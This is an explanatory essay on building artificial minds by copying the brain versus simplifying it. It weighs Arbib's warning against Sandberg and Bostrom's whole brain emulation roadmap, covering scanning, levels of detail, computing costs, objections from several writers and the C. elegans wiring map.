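# Building artificial minds on biological models: copying the brain versus simplifying it

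## The argument for copying the brain, and Arbib's warning

People trying to build an artificial mind can follow the biological brain closely, loosely or hardly at all. Whole brain emulation, the closest approach, is the proposal to scan an entire brain, model its cells, and run the model on a computer so that it behaves as the original did. Artificial neural networks, the programs behind most present-day AI, consist of many simple connected units, and training on data adjusts the strengths of the connections. They take little more from the brain than the idea of units joined in a network. Other models fall between these two, keeping some of the brain's organisation and dropping the rest.

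People have long disagreed about how much of the brain's structure an artificial mind should copy. Some argue that the surest way to build intelligence at or above the human level is to reuse the structure that evolution has already produced, since the best model of a brain is a brain. Other writers attribute an opposing warning to Michael Arbib, a brain theorist and computer scientist, that a model that duplicates the brain is no more illuminating than the brain itself. Both claims sound like common sense, and whether they conflict depends on what a model is and what someone wants it for.

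### Neurons and what models leave out

A brain consists largely of nerve cells, or neurons, that signal to one another across junctions called synapses. *Introducing the Neuron*, from a handbook of brain theory that Arbib edited, describes how they do this. There is a voltage between the inside and outside of a neuron, and signals from other cells shift it when they arrive at the cell body or at the branching input fibres, called dendrites. If the shift at the root of the output fibre, the axon, exceeds a threshold, a pulse called a spike runs down the axon without fading. At the axon's tips the spike usually releases a chemical, which crosses a gap and pushes the voltage of the next cell towards its threshold (an excitatory synapse) or away from it (an inhibitory one). One spike is rarely enough to make the next cell fire, but many together can. Some simple animals have only a few hundred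 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a single one may carry 10,000 synapses or more.

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published an abstraction of all this in 1943. In their model, time advances in steps, and a neuron fires in a given step if the sum of its inputs reaches a threshold. The leaky integrate-and-fire model is slightly richer, because its neuron also loses charge slowly as it sums its inputs. Both models leave out the neuron's shape.

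A neuron's shape can affect what it computes, as the neuroscientist Wilfrid Rall shows. In his example, a cell has four synapses in a row, A to D, with D farthest from the axon and each synapse under its own light receptor. A voltage change that spreads passively along a dendrite arrives later and weaker the farther it travels. If light strikes all four receptors at once, the four changes reach the axon one after another, and their sum may never cross the threshold. If a spot of light sweeps from D to A at the right speed, the changes that have farther to travel start earlier, so all four peaks arrive together and the cell fires. A sweep from A to D doesn't have this effect. A single cell can therefore detect the direction of movement, and a model that replaced it with a shapeless threshold unit would lose that ability, perhaps without the modeller noticing.

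This does not justify copying every detail of the brain. Podnieks (2018), in *Philosophy of Modeling*, collects definitions of a model from several mid-century thinkers, which share the idea that a model replaces its target for some purpose. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, called an object A* a model of A to the extent that an observer could use A* to answer questions that interested the observer about A. Whether A* is a good model therefore depends on the observer and the questions. The psychologist Kenneth Craik, writing in 1943, gave the example of Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys on levers. It looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations of various frequencies, and their sum closely follows the height of the tide at a given place.

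### Simulation and emulation

A tide predictor can forecast the tide correctly without containing any water. Matching results in this way might not be enough for somebody who wants to copy a brain, so *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguishes simulation from emulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation also reproduces the inner causal processes that produce them, at a stated level of detail.

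They give a formal version in a footnote. Let a system S have a state x(t), which changes by a rule f under an input I and yields an output by a rule g:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

Let a second system T have its own state and its own rules:

X(t+1) = F(I, X(t)),  O(t) = G(X(t))

T simulates S if it produces the same outputs, within a tolerance, when given the same inputs and a matching starting state. T also emulates S if F = f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. The extra condition excludes cases where the outputs agree only because G was chosen to produce that result.

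A toy example shows how much the two can differ. One box has a button and a lamp, and once a second somebody either presses the button or does not. The box's state is a count from 0 to 3. For each press, f adds one to the count, or returns it to 0 if it was 3. The lamp is on whenever the count is 3. A second box contains a wheel with four notches, which turns one notch per press and closes the lamp's circuit at the last notch. The parts and the names of the states are different, but the rule is the same, so the wheel emulates the counter.

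A third box keeps a list of everything that has happened at the button since the start, second by second, and looks the list up in a printed table that gives the correct lamp setting for every possible history. From outside, nobody could tell it from the counter. Inside, F merely adds the latest event to the list, and the table, which is G, does all the work. No relabelling turns four states into an ever-growing stock of histories. The price is steep, too: to cover the first twenty seconds the table needs 2,097,150 entries, and in the twenty-first second it runs out. (The formula in the footnote is stricter than its wording here. It also requires the two states to stay close to each other, which makes sense only where both systems describe their states in the same variables. The table fails that requirement although its outputs are perfect.)

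The difference shows when something goes wrong. If the wheel is jolted forward a notch, it errs exactly as the counter would if a fault added one to its count. The third box has no part that corresponds to the count, so it cannot be disturbed in the same way. Anyone who wants to know what a stroke or a drug would do to a brain needs the inner process as well as the outputs. Behaviour alone does not settle what that process is because, as Webb (2001) notes in *Can robots make good models of biological behaviour?*, two systems that behave alike need not be driven by the same mechanism. It therefore helps to distinguish behavioural fidelity, which is how closely a model's behaviour matches the animal's, from biological fidelity, which is how closely its inner workings do.

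Chaos complicates the definition. A system of as few as three neurons can be chaotic, so that two runs with almost identical starting states drift apart until they have nothing in common. If a brain is chaotic, no copy could track it step for step. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a weaker standard, that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that whatever the copy does is something the original might have done. They think a computer could meet this standard because of the physical Church-Turing thesis, which claims that a universal computer can compute every function that a physical system computes. They add that even if the thesis is true, the computation may not be feasible.

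### The cat

In a 1945 paper on the role of models in science, the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth and the mathematician Norbert Wiener, two founders of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), wrote that "the best material model of a cat is another, or preferably the same, cat." The slogan about brains comes from this remark.

Rosenblueth and Wiener's remark that the best material model of a cat is another cat, preferably the same one, is an argument for abstraction, not for copying brains. In the passages that Podnieks reproduces, they argue that no substantial part of the universe is simple enough to grasp or control without abstraction, which means replacing a thing with a model of similar but simpler structure. Partial models are imperfect, but science has no other means of understanding, because its main tool is the human mind, which is finite. On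 this view a perfect model of a cat would be useless, since whoever had it would face the same animal as before. Webb accordingly puts the cat that serves as its own model at the zero point of a space of possible models. Every working model lies some distance from that point, because it includes fewer details, uses another material, or matches the behaviour only roughly.

### The argument for reuse

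That does not dispose of the case for copying, which can do without the cat. Set out in steps, it runs like this:

1. Brains are the only systems that have demonstrably produced general intelligence.
2. Evolution found their design through an enormously long search, and whoever copies the design need not pay for the search again.
3. Copying the parts of a brain and their connections takes less insight than designing a working whole.
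4. Engineers can improve a copy once it runs.
5. So copying the brain is the surest route to intelligence at the human level, and from there to intelligence above it.

The argument for copying the brain appeals mostly because it claims that we could do so without understanding the whole, as a clerk can copy a book in a language he can't read. Sandberg and Bostrom present this as an important hypothesis. They suggest that emulating a brain requires only a database of the necessary low-level facts about it and the local rules by which its state changes from moment to moment. Copying also has a definite end point, whereas AI research, in their view in 2008, had no clear measure of its distance from success.

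Copying a brain requires knowing which of its properties matter. Sandberg and Bostrom define an emulation as a model that has all the relevant properties of the original, and they call the question of which properties are relevant crucial. They give the example of software that emulates an old computer. It normally reproduces the processor's operations and the contents of the memory and ignores the underlying electronics, but it may have to include the electronics if the machine produced an analogue video effect. Engineers know where to draw the line for computers because they designed them. For brains, where to draw it is still a research question, including whether a model needs the details that make Rall's cell direction-sensitive. Answering that question fully takes some insight into how brains work, though copying a brain may still take much less insight than designing a mind.

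A familiar objection to the appeal to evolution is that natural selection shaped a brain that had to grow from a single cell, run on about twenty watts and fit through a birth canal. Some of its structure presumably meets those demands and would be useless in a machine. This is a more serious problem for people who want to copy the brain selectively, because they need to know which features to leave out. Copying everything avoids that question but requires extra scanning and computing.

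The argument that brains are the only proof that general intelligence is possible was stronger in 2008 than it is now. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), the neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris describes current AI as "discovering new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating human biology. If there are several routes, the existence of brains shows that one of them works, but not which is the shortest or the safest.

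The step about improvement covers two kinds of change. A running copy is software, so its owner could duplicate it, and could speed it up if the hardware allowed, without knowing how it thinks. Making it think better, rather than faster or in greater numbers, seems to require knowing what its parts do, which copying was supposed to make unnecessary. The argument is therefore more convincing as a case for reaching human-level intelligence than for surpassing it.

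Rodney Brooks, a roboticist, makes a more general complaint in *Avoid the cerebral blind alley*. For decades, he observes, researchers have explained the brain as a kind of computer, and those explanations do not capture all its complexities. Engineers who now model their machines on the brain may be using a picture that came from machines in the first place, and he thinks this will probably not be enough. The complaint applies to anyone who copies a theory of the brain. It has less force against someone who emulates a brain from a scan, although they still have to choose equations for the neurons, and those equations come from the same tradition.

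### Arbib's warning

Arbib earned his doctorate in 1963 at MIT, where, according to Information Philosopher's *Michael Arbib*, he worked under Wiener, who co-wrote the remark about the cat. The warning against duplicating the brain is attributed to Arbib in varying words, and it fits the way he worked.

The main statement of that method is Arbib's book *The Metaphorical Brain 2* (1989). A review by the computer scientist John Barnden, *Michael A. Arbib, The Metaphorical Brain 2* (1998), reports that Arbib regarded any scientific theory, including his own theory of the brain, as a metaphor for its target. Arbib also insisted on tools for describing what brains do at a level above networks of neurons. His tool was the schema, which is something like the description of a process. A perceptual schema detects a particular kind of thing in the surroundings, and a motor schema specifies a movement.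 At any moment, many active instances of schemas run side by side, competing and cooperating. To explain how a toad catches prey, for example, Arbib proposed one perceptual schema for a barrier in the way, one for a chasm, and one for prey with no obstacle in front of it. Arbib (2003), in *Rana computatrix to human language*, describes a family of models of how a frog's vision guides its movements, named *Rana computatrix*, mock Latin for "the computing frog".

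None of this is a copy of a frog, and a small case in Barnden's review shows why. A small network can compute AND at one moment and OR at the next, with a single input switching it between them, yet contain no separate part for either job. One McCulloch-Pitts neuron with three equally weighted inputs and a threshold of two can do this. While the third input is off, the neuron fires only if both of the others are on, so it computes AND. While the third input is on, either of the others is enough, so it computes OR. A complete wiring diagram would record three wires and a threshold, but someone would still have to work out that the third wire switches the neuron between two functions. Functional understanding means knowing what a part of the brain computes and why it is organised as it is, as opposed to what it is made of and how it is wired. Working this out takes a minute for three wires,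 but nobody knows how to do it for 86 billion neurons.

Barnden lists several problems with Arbib's approach. Nothing in the book shows that the toad has three separate schemas rather than one from which the different behaviours emerge. Arbib admitted that he could not explain how neural circuits could run several instances of the same schema at once. Barnden found the whole theory rather speculative. Simplifying the brain can also mean dividing it in the wrong places, as neuroscientists have done before. Early in the twentieth century, many physiologists tried to explain behaviour as combinations of simple reflexes, though Charles Sherrington, a leading researcher on reflexes, called the simple reflex a convenient fiction.

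Jorge Luis Borges illustrated the opposite mistake in a one-paragraph story of 1946, in which an empire's mapmakers produce a map that is as large as the empire and matches it point for point. Later generations find it useless and leave it to decay. The map has no errors, but nobody can carry it or see more of it at a glance than of the country itself. Management scientists describe a similar problem as Bonini's paradox, after Charles Bonini, who built an early computer simulation of a business firm. The paradox is that a model of a complex system becomes less understandable as it becomes more complete. Webb quotes Patricia Churchland and colleagues, neuroscientists who wrote in 1990 that a model faithful in every detail "is as likely to be incomprehensible as the system itself", which is Arbib's warning in nearly the same words.

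More detail does not guarantee more realism. Webb borrows an example from the ecologist Richard Levins. A model with a single variable for "nutrients" can be truer to a real ecosystem than one with separate variables for nitrogen and oxygen, if the second model leaves out all the other nutrients. Writing about Mazviita Chirimuuta's book *The Brain Abstracted*, the philosopher Mark Sprevak holds in *Reinterpreting Neurocomputational Models* that for many local purposes, a simple model that is good enough is preferable to one that tries to map every detail.

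Taken literally, though, the warning is too strong. A working copy of a brain would be easier to study than a brain, because its owner could read out any variable, stop it, damage one connection, and run the same second again. Sandberg and Bostrom expect an emulation to be an ideal test bed for neuroscience, and they think that even a bare parts list of the brain would be immensely useful, much as genome data have been in cell biology. Webb cites the neuroscientist Idan Segev for a related point, that modellers need detailed models to find out which simplifications are safe. Sejnowski, Koch and Churchland (1988), in *Computational Neuroscience*, include both the computing power for realistic simulations and the insights from simplifying models among the changes in their field. The warning is still right that having access to every part of a brain is different from explaining how it works.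 A copy with one number per synapse would hold hundreds of trillions of numbers, and its owner would still have to decide which to look at.

### Producing intelligence and understanding it

The two positions now seem less opposed, because the argument for reuse is about producing intelligence and Arbib's warning is about understanding it. Having children produces new human minds, but it has not taught any parent how a mind works. Conversely, Georg von Békésy used a strip of rubber in place of the membrane in the inner ear to study how the ear separates pitches, and this helped to explain hearing even though the rubber could not hear.

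Sandberg and Bostrom want the copy built, but they concede Arbib's point. They write that functional understanding is logically separate from knowledge of the details, and that one might learn every component and interaction in a brain without gaining any insight into how these produce intelligence. They also allow that the simplified models which explain the brain's functions might not show intelligence themselves. The two positions conflict only when someone confuses building intelligence with explaining it, either by offering a faithful copy as an explanation or by rejecting a plan to build intelligence because it would explain nothing. Each project therefore needs separate judgments on whether it produced intelligent behaviour and whether it explained any.

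People often use a line from the physicist Richard Feynman to connect the goals again. "What I cannot create, I do not understand" was on his blackboard when he died in 1988. The line implies that if you understand a thing, you can create it. People who quote it in support of copying the brain usually need the converse, that if you can create a thing, you understand it. That doesn't follow, and it is false, since parents create children without understanding how their brains work.

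The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg had a better account of how building helps. His book *Vehicles* (1984) describes imaginary carts with a few sensors and motors. One cart has two light sensors at the front and a motor on each back wheel. Each sensor is connected to the motor on its own side, so that more light means more speed. A lamp on the left speeds up the left wheel, and the cart swerves away to the right. If the two wires are crossed, the cart turns towards the lamp and drives at it faster and faster. An observer who saw only the behaviour might describe the first cart as afraid and the second as aggressive, and would struggle to guess that only the wiring differs. The builder already knows this. Braitenberg called this the law of uphill analysis and downhill invention, meaning that it is easier to build a circuit that does something interesting than to work out from outside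 how an existing one does it.

The rule favours Arbib's way of working, in which a modeller invents a small mechanism, knows why it works, and then asks whether the frog has one like it. It is less useful to someone who copies a brain from a scan, because nobody invented that circuit. Even with a perfect copy, she would still have to work out how the circuit works, though she could stop, open and restart it as often as she liked.

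## The 2008 roadmap for emulating a human brain

Sandberg and Bostrom turned the argument for reuse into an engineering plan. They drafted it around a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing discussed what it would take to emulate a human brain. Because nobody could yet build what they were planning, they adopted the computer scientist Nick Szabo's rule that whoever designs a theoretical technology should also list its untested assumptions and propose experiments on them. This makes the plan easy to criticise, since they had already marked most of the places where it could fail.

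*Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* assumes that a computer can compute everything in the brain that affects behaviour, and that the brain's details stop mattering below some scale. Scientists must be able to model the parts at that scale accurately, and a computer that someone could actually build must be able to run the result. It also assumes that accurate behaviour requires simulating only the brain and some parts of the body.

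### Scan, interpret, simulate

The roadmap describes a scan that destroys the brain. Technicians would fix or freeze the tissue, cut it into slices about 50 nanometres thick, and image the slices with electron microscopes. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres across, so the images need pixels about 5 nanometres wide. At that resolution a human brain contains about 1.1 × 10²¹ volume elements. An electron microscope in 2008 recorded about a million of them per second, so a single microscope would have needed about 35 million years to scan the whole brain.

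Sandberg and Bostrom propose imaging the brain with 1,000 microscopes working in parallel. If each microscope has 1,000 beams and only a tenth of the brain needs the full resolution, imaging would take a little under four years. Slicing the brain would take another 1,000 machines three and a half years, even if each worked ten times as fast as the device available in 2008.

Next, software has to follow every cell from slice to slice, find the synapses, and work out how each cell and synapse behaves. People who traced cell membranes by hand needed one to two hours per cubic micrometre. A human brain has about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ cubic micrometres, so a lone tracer would need at least 160 billion years. Sandberg and Bostrom expected image processing to solve the tracing problem. They were less sure about function, because an image shows a synapse's shape but not its strength. Shape gives some clues,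 since synapses with a thick band of material on the receiving side are mostly excitatory and those with a thin band seem to be inhibitory. But some synapses are silent, meaning they lack a certain receptor until stimulation switches them on, and they look like the others in an electron micrograph. The scan would therefore have to detect the receptors as well. Sandberg and Bostrom consider getting the model's settings out of the images the hardest and least understood step.

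The computer then runs the model with a simulated or robotic body and some surroundings, since people deprived of sensation and movement develop mental deficits within days. The spinal cord also matters because it learns, and an emulation without it might be paralysed for months of its own time while it adapted to a generic replacement. Including the cord adds only about 13.5 million neurons.

The scan captures the brain's structure but not its activity, so losing anything the brain held only as a pattern of firing seems unavoidable. The roadmap predicts that an emulated person would probably have amnesia for the time just before the scan, but nothing much worse, because people have recovered from near-drowning in cold water after their brain activity had stopped.

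### Eleven levels of detail

How much the scan must record depends on how finely the model divides the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom use a scale of eleven levels, adapted from one the neuroscientist John Fiala introduced at the workshop. Each level from 4 to 10 includes everything in the level before it.

| Level | Name | What the model adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | Information and operations on it, as in classic AI |
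| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Brain areas as modules, and the links between them |
| 3 | Analog network population model | Groups of neurons, each with an average activity |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Single spikes, and synapses whose state changes |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels (pores that let charged atoms through the cell membrane) |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules |
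| 7 | Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, and the activity of genes |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell they are |
| 10 | Behaviour of single molecules | The position of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Models further down the table need more data and computing power but less insight, because anyone can look up the mechanics of molecules, while nobody fully knows what a brain area computes. A level 1 model would run on modest hardware, but nobody knows enough to write one.

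In an informal poll, most of the workshop's participants thought that emulation would need a level between 4 and 6. Two were more hopeful about simpler models. Two others thought that the first emulations might need parts of levels 8 and 9, and that experience would later allow most of a mature emulation to run at level 4 or 5. Fiala thought that level 4 was the minimum needed to capture an individual brain, and that capturing everything its cells compute would probably take level 6 or deeper.

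The consensus was a guess by a small group who had accepted an invitation to discuss brain emulation. According to the roadmap, the microscopes of 2008 already had the resolution needed down to level 5, and what remained was the very large engineering job of scaling them up. Beyond level 5, sharper pictures help little, because the scan has to identify proteins and other chemicals throughout the brain. Nobody had a method for that, so it was still an unsolved scientific problem.

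### Scale separation

The plan depends on there being a level of detail below which a modeller need not go. Physicists call a system scale-separated when its large-scale behaviour can be predicted without tracking the smaller scales in detail. In a laser, countless atoms interact with an electromagnetic field, but a model of how a few patterns of light, called modes, grow and decay predicts the beam accurately. Turbulence lacks this separation. Small eddies keep influencing the large ones, so nobody can predict the large ones without simulating the small ones too.

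Computers work because their designers separated the bits from the electrical details of the circuit. The voltage on a wire fluctuates, but the next component treats anything near the high value as a 1 and passes on a clean 1, which removes the fluctuation at every step. Someone can therefore emulate an old computer from its bits alone and ignore the currents.

The formal definition of emulation requires a rule f for getting from one state to the next, and without scale separation a model may have no such rule. Suppose that a model contains only the voltages in a brain, but that the brain's next state also depends on where certain molecules are. Two brains with identical voltages could then go on to do different things, and no rule about voltages could be right for both. Such a model might still reproduce a particular rhythm or reflex, but it could not be an emulation. The modeller would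 have to include finer detail, perhaps down to the atoms. Details below that level probably don't matter, but no practical computer could simulate a brain atom by atom. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain turned out to have no suitable scale.

Experimenters have changed an animal's decision about what it sensed by stimulating a single neuron, which is evidence that small events in a brain can have large effects. This counts against models at level 3, which average over groups of neurons, but it leaves open whether anything smaller than a neuron matters in the same way. *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* suggests that the separation might lie at the synapse, because a simple rule for how a synapse passes on signals and changes its strength might replace all the chemistry inside it. The proposed test is to emulate a small piece of nervous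 tissue at several levels and compare each model with the real tissue. If a model at some level reproduces what the tissue computes, the details below that level do not matter, at least for that piece.

### Storage and computing power

A rough estimate of the model's size starts from the synapses, because they far outnumber the cells. Take 86 billion neurons with an average of 7,000 synapses each:

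8.6 × 10¹⁰ × 7,000 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁴ synapses

Storing the strength of each synapse in four bytes would take about 2.4 petabytes, which would fit on 120 hard disks of 20 terabytes.

That is a minimum, because the model must also record which neuron each synapse contacts. Numbering 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, so storing this address takes more space than storing the synapse's strength. Many synapses also weaken or strengthen briefly when they are active, and modelling this takes one to three more variables. Some models of how a synapse learns track 30 or more substances, and storing four bytes for each of 30 substances at every synapse would take about 72 petabytes. The raw images would take far more, about 10²¹ bytes, so Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that software should extract what it needs from each block of tissue and then discard the images.

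The computing power required grows much faster with detail. The roadmap reproduces the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich's figures for the number of arithmetic operations needed to simulate various model neurons for one millisecond. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, from 1952, describes how ion channels produce a spike. A compartment model divides the neuron into segments, each with its own voltage and channels, and each segment takes roughly as much computation as a whole neuron in the simpler version. Multiplying the figure for one neuron by the brain's 86 billion neurons gives the computing power needed to run a brain at normal speed, excluding its synapses.

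| Model neuron | Level | Operations per neuron per millisecond | Operations per second for 86 billion neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrate-and-fire | 4 | 5 | 4 × 10¹⁴ |
| Izhikevich's simplified model | 4 | 13 | 1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, one compartment | 5 | 1,200 | 1 × 10¹⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley, 1,000 to 10,000 compartments | 5 | 1.2 to 12 million | 10²⁰ to 10²¹ |

The first supercomputer to pass 10¹⁸ operations per second did so in 2022. It had power to spare for the first three rows, but the last would take a hundred to a thousand such machines. A simulation from the mid-2000s suggests that the synapses would add a good deal. It contained 22 million neurons of six compartments each, with 11 billion synapses, and it needed 5,942 seconds to compute one second of activity on hardware rated at 11.5 trillion operations per second. At the same cost per synapse, a human brain at normal speed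 would need about 4 × 10²¹ operations per second. (A machine's rated speed overstates the arithmetic a program really does, so this figure is probably too high.)

Beyond level 5, the model must also simulate chemical reactions, and if it tracks single ion channels and enzymes, its time steps must be 10 to 1,000 times shorter. At level 11, the computation may be impossible in practice, and quantum limits on measurement might already prevent the necessary scan.

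A model can be larger than a human brain without reproducing one accurately. In 2005 Izhikevich simulated a network with 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁵ synapses, more than a human brain has, on 27 ordinary processors, taking 50 days for each second of activity. To save memory, the program regenerated the connections from a formula whenever it needed them instead of storing them. Emulation cannot use this shortcut because a particular person's connections do not come from a formula.

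### What would count as success

Sandberg and Bostrom list nine criteria in order of ambition. The lowest three are a parts list of the brain, a complete scan, and a database that combines the two, none of which is an emulation. A functional emulation shows basic activity typical of a brain, such as slow-wave sleep. A species-generic emulation shows the full range of human behaviour and learning. An individual emulation resembles the scanned brain more than it resembles any other, and keeps most of its memories and skills.

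The last three criteria are about the person being emulated. The emulation might fill that person's place in a job or a family so well that acquaintances could not tell the difference. It might be conscious in the way the original was, or it might be the same person. The roadmap mostly leaves these criteria aside, because nobody knows how to test for consciousness or identity.

None of the nine criteria requires an explanation of the brain, and they vary greatly in how much intelligence they demand. A model that only sleeps could meet the criterion for a functional emulation. The roadmap proposes a more telling test for an invertebrate such as a snail or an insect: train the animal before scanning it, then check whether the emulation responds as the animal had learned to. A generic model of the species would fail this test even if it were lifelike.

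### How much understanding the plan needs

The roadmap's central claim is that emulating a brain requires little understanding of how it works as a whole. Some neuroscientists suspect, for instance, that the brain binds the features of an object together by making groups of neurons fire in rhythm. If that is true, a correct simulation of the neurons will produce the rhythm even if the modeller has never heard of the idea.

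Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that "brain emulation cannot be achieved without some functional understanding." Modellers need theories to tell them which data are relevant, and they need to know something about what a piece of brain does before they can check whether their copy of it works. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore recommend the retina as an early target, because researchers know fairly well what goes in, what comes out and what happens between. Cortical columns are among the most heavily studied structures in the brain, but Sandberg and Bostrom warn that a copy of one would be hard to develop because nobody has properly characterised a column's inputs, outputs and function. Realistically, then, emulating a brain requires a good understanding of cells and synapses but only a slight understanding of the whole brain.

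Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, doubts that even this is enough. He draws on the neurologist Todd Feinberg, who thinks that no layer of the brain stands above the others and that recognising a face, for example, takes all of them working at once. If so, Shores argues, we cannot copy the lowest level and expect the rest to follow, because we would first have to understand the higher levels. I see no reason to accept this, since a copy of every neuron and connection would include all the layers and the way they work together. Feinberg's view, if correct, is a problem for attempts to explain the brain one layer at a time.

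### Cells or brains

In the post *Brains Simpler Than Brain Cells?*, the economist Robin Hanson, who took part in the workshop, argues for emulation by comparing it with ordinary AI. According to Hanson, both routes to human-level AI start from understanding something well enough to replace it. Ordinary AI needs a substitute for nearly everything useful that a whole brain does, while emulation needs substitutes only for brain cells, which take in signals, change their internal state and send signals out. Emulation also needs scans and computers, but simpler cells would make both easier, so the choice between the routes depends on whether cells or brains are easier to model.

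Hanson thinks the best substitute for a brain cell is probably simpler than the best substitute for a whole brain. The reverse is possible, even though a brain cannot be simpler than the cells it contains. But he argues that two things would have to be true: there is a far simpler way to make a human-level mind than the one evolution found, and evolution's way depended on complicated cells that no modeller could simplify. He finds this unlikely because much of a cell's machinery serves to keep it alive, which a model can ignore. What cells do for the brain also looks simple in the parts that scientists have managed to emulate, such as those that first process sight and sound.

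Part of Hanson's case has aged badly. He pointed out that successful artificial systems had done only a small range of human tasks, but trained networks now converse, write software and do much else, while nobody has emulated a human brain. His comparison also assumed that engineers must understand whatever they replace. The people who train a large network choose its units and learning rule but often cannot explain what it has learned. Training therefore offers a way around the difficulty he expected to hold ordinary AI back.

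### What a wiring diagram leaves out

In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) thinks that a connectome, a map of the neurons and the synapses that join them, would not be enough to reproduce a mind. Dopamine, serotonin and other neuromodulators change how neurons respond and can switch whole circuits on or off, and hormones from outside the brain affect behaviour too. A drug can quickly bring on sleep, calm or hallucinations, probably without changing the wiring.

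This is a strong objection to copying the wiring alone, but Sandberg and Bostrom never proposed that. Level 5 includes the effects of neuromodulators on the cell membrane, and level 6 includes the concentrations of neurotransmitters. They say that modelling all such interactions is probably crucial. In 2008 researchers knew of about 10 major neurotransmitters and more than 200 neuromodulators. One estimate, based on the number of receptors in the human genome with no known partner, was that around 50 more remained to be found. Sandberg and Bostrom think the undiscovered ones very likely matter but would be only a minor problem to include, since they should work like the known ones. That may be too optimistic, because elsewhere they describe measuring and modelling all these interactions as a sizeable challenge.

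Mandelbaum expects this move to finer detail and argues that it loses emulation's main attraction, because the deeper the level that matters, the more we have to know and upload. He is right that we would need more data. But knowing more facts about molecules is different from understanding the mind, and on the roadmap's scale the deeper levels require less understanding. Finer detail makes emulation take more resources, but it still avoids the problem of having to understand the mind.

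His other argument concerns consciousness. Some theories identify a conscious state by its role, such as being available to reasoning and speech, and a computer could reproduce that role. The philosopher Ned Block defends a rival biological theory, in which consciousness depends on the brain's particular machinery. Block relies partly on an experiment in which people glimpse three rows of four letters. Without a cue, they can name only three or four of the twelve letters. If a cue picks out any one row just afterwards, they can name three or four of the letters in that row. Block concludes that they consciously saw more than they could report, and therefore that being conscious cannot be the same as being available for report.

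Mandelbaum claims only that the biological theory is a live possibility. If it is true, an emulation might feel nothing. He thinks desire and motivation seem to involve feeling, so the emulation might also want nothing, and would then do no work. Hanson told the journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that emulations would inherit their desires from the code that evolution gave humans. The definition of emulation supports him, because a copy that reproduces the causal process by which a person gets up and goes to work will also go to work, whatever it feels. The argument about motivation therefore succeeds only against a copy that leaves out some of the causes of behaviour, and the missing neuromodulators were already a sufficient objection to such a copy. Whether an emulation would feel anything remains an open question, and it is important to anybody who hopes to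 survive as one.

### The complexity of a synapse

In *Brain vs. Machine*, the biologist Dennis Bray objects that a synapse contains many hundreds of kinds of protein, and he thinks it fatuous to represent it with a single line of code. Such a model would leave out the constant replacement of molecules, the growth and shrinkage of synapses during learning, and the influence of hormones, blood flow and glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells). Bray also writes that even a huge network would be "just another electric doll" without an equivalent of the years of development and learning that a living brain needs.

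Supporters of emulation reply that complicated parts can have simple effects. Izhikevich's simplified neuron has two variables and takes about a hundredth of the computation of the Hodgkin–Huxley model, yet it can reproduce at least as many of the firing patterns on his list. Sandberg and Bostrom hope that synapses can be simplified in a similar way. Roughly 200 kinds of molecule are involved in changing a synapse's strength, but many may do the same few jobs. Sandberg and Bostrom think a handful of variables would cover most of what experimenters observe, though they admit that nobody has a firm estimate. Izhikevich's model is encouraging but limited evidence, because it covers the spikes of a neuron without dendrites over short periods, while learning continues for a lifetime.

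Development is the easier half of the objection to answer. A scan of an adult brain would record the results of growing up, so the emulation would not have to repeat it, but it would have to keep learning. According to *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, an emulation whose synapses couldn't change would be a severely confused mind, unable to form new lasting memories.

Bray was optimistic about machine intelligence. In the same 2011 piece, he expected machines to match human performance on any specified intellectual task within a decade, and he suggested that copying the brain in every detail might then matter less. That prediction was too early. He treated reproducing a brain as a separate goal, and thought science was still in the dark ages when it came to achieving it.

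### Building without understanding

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that building a mind without understanding it is always the hardest way to do it. He compares this approach to early flying machines that had feathers and a beak but did not fly. He challenges those who disagree to name one system that anyone has reverse-engineered by copying its smallest parts without understanding how the higher levels worked.

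Yudkowsky (2002), in *How Kurzweil lost the Singularity*, complained that the inventor Ray Kurzweil would never admit that a general understanding of intelligence might even speed things up. He thought this was because it is easier to persuade an audience that we can model the brain than that we can understand intelligence. In a later reply, which Hanson quotes in *Kurzweil Rejects Ems*, Kurzweil denies proposing to simulate a whole brain from the bottom up without understanding how it processes information. He wants to study the brain for methods that can speed up work on AI.

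That leaves Hanson to defend emulation without understanding. Copying appeals to him because, as he writes in the same post, he expects progress in understanding the brain's organisation to be long and slow. As an example, he told Horgan that people who want to run an old program on a new computer can write an emulator for the old machine without knowing how the program works. This comes close to meeting Yudkowsky's challenge, but an old processor usually comes with documentation that lists every instruction and its effect, and neuroscientists would have to work out the equivalent for each type of cell.

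## The worm whose wiring was mapped first

Neuroscientists have described the nervous system of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* more completely than any other animal's. The worm is about a millimetre long and lives for about two weeks. An adult hermaphrodite, the form that most laboratories study, has 302 neurons, and biologists can name each one because the same cells recur in every animal. These neurons let the worm crawl, look for food, lay eggs, sleep, and learn which smells go with a meal. John White and colleagues published its wiring in 1986. Decades later, nobody has produced an emulation of the worm that the field accepts, which suggests that copying a nervous system takes more than a map of its parts.

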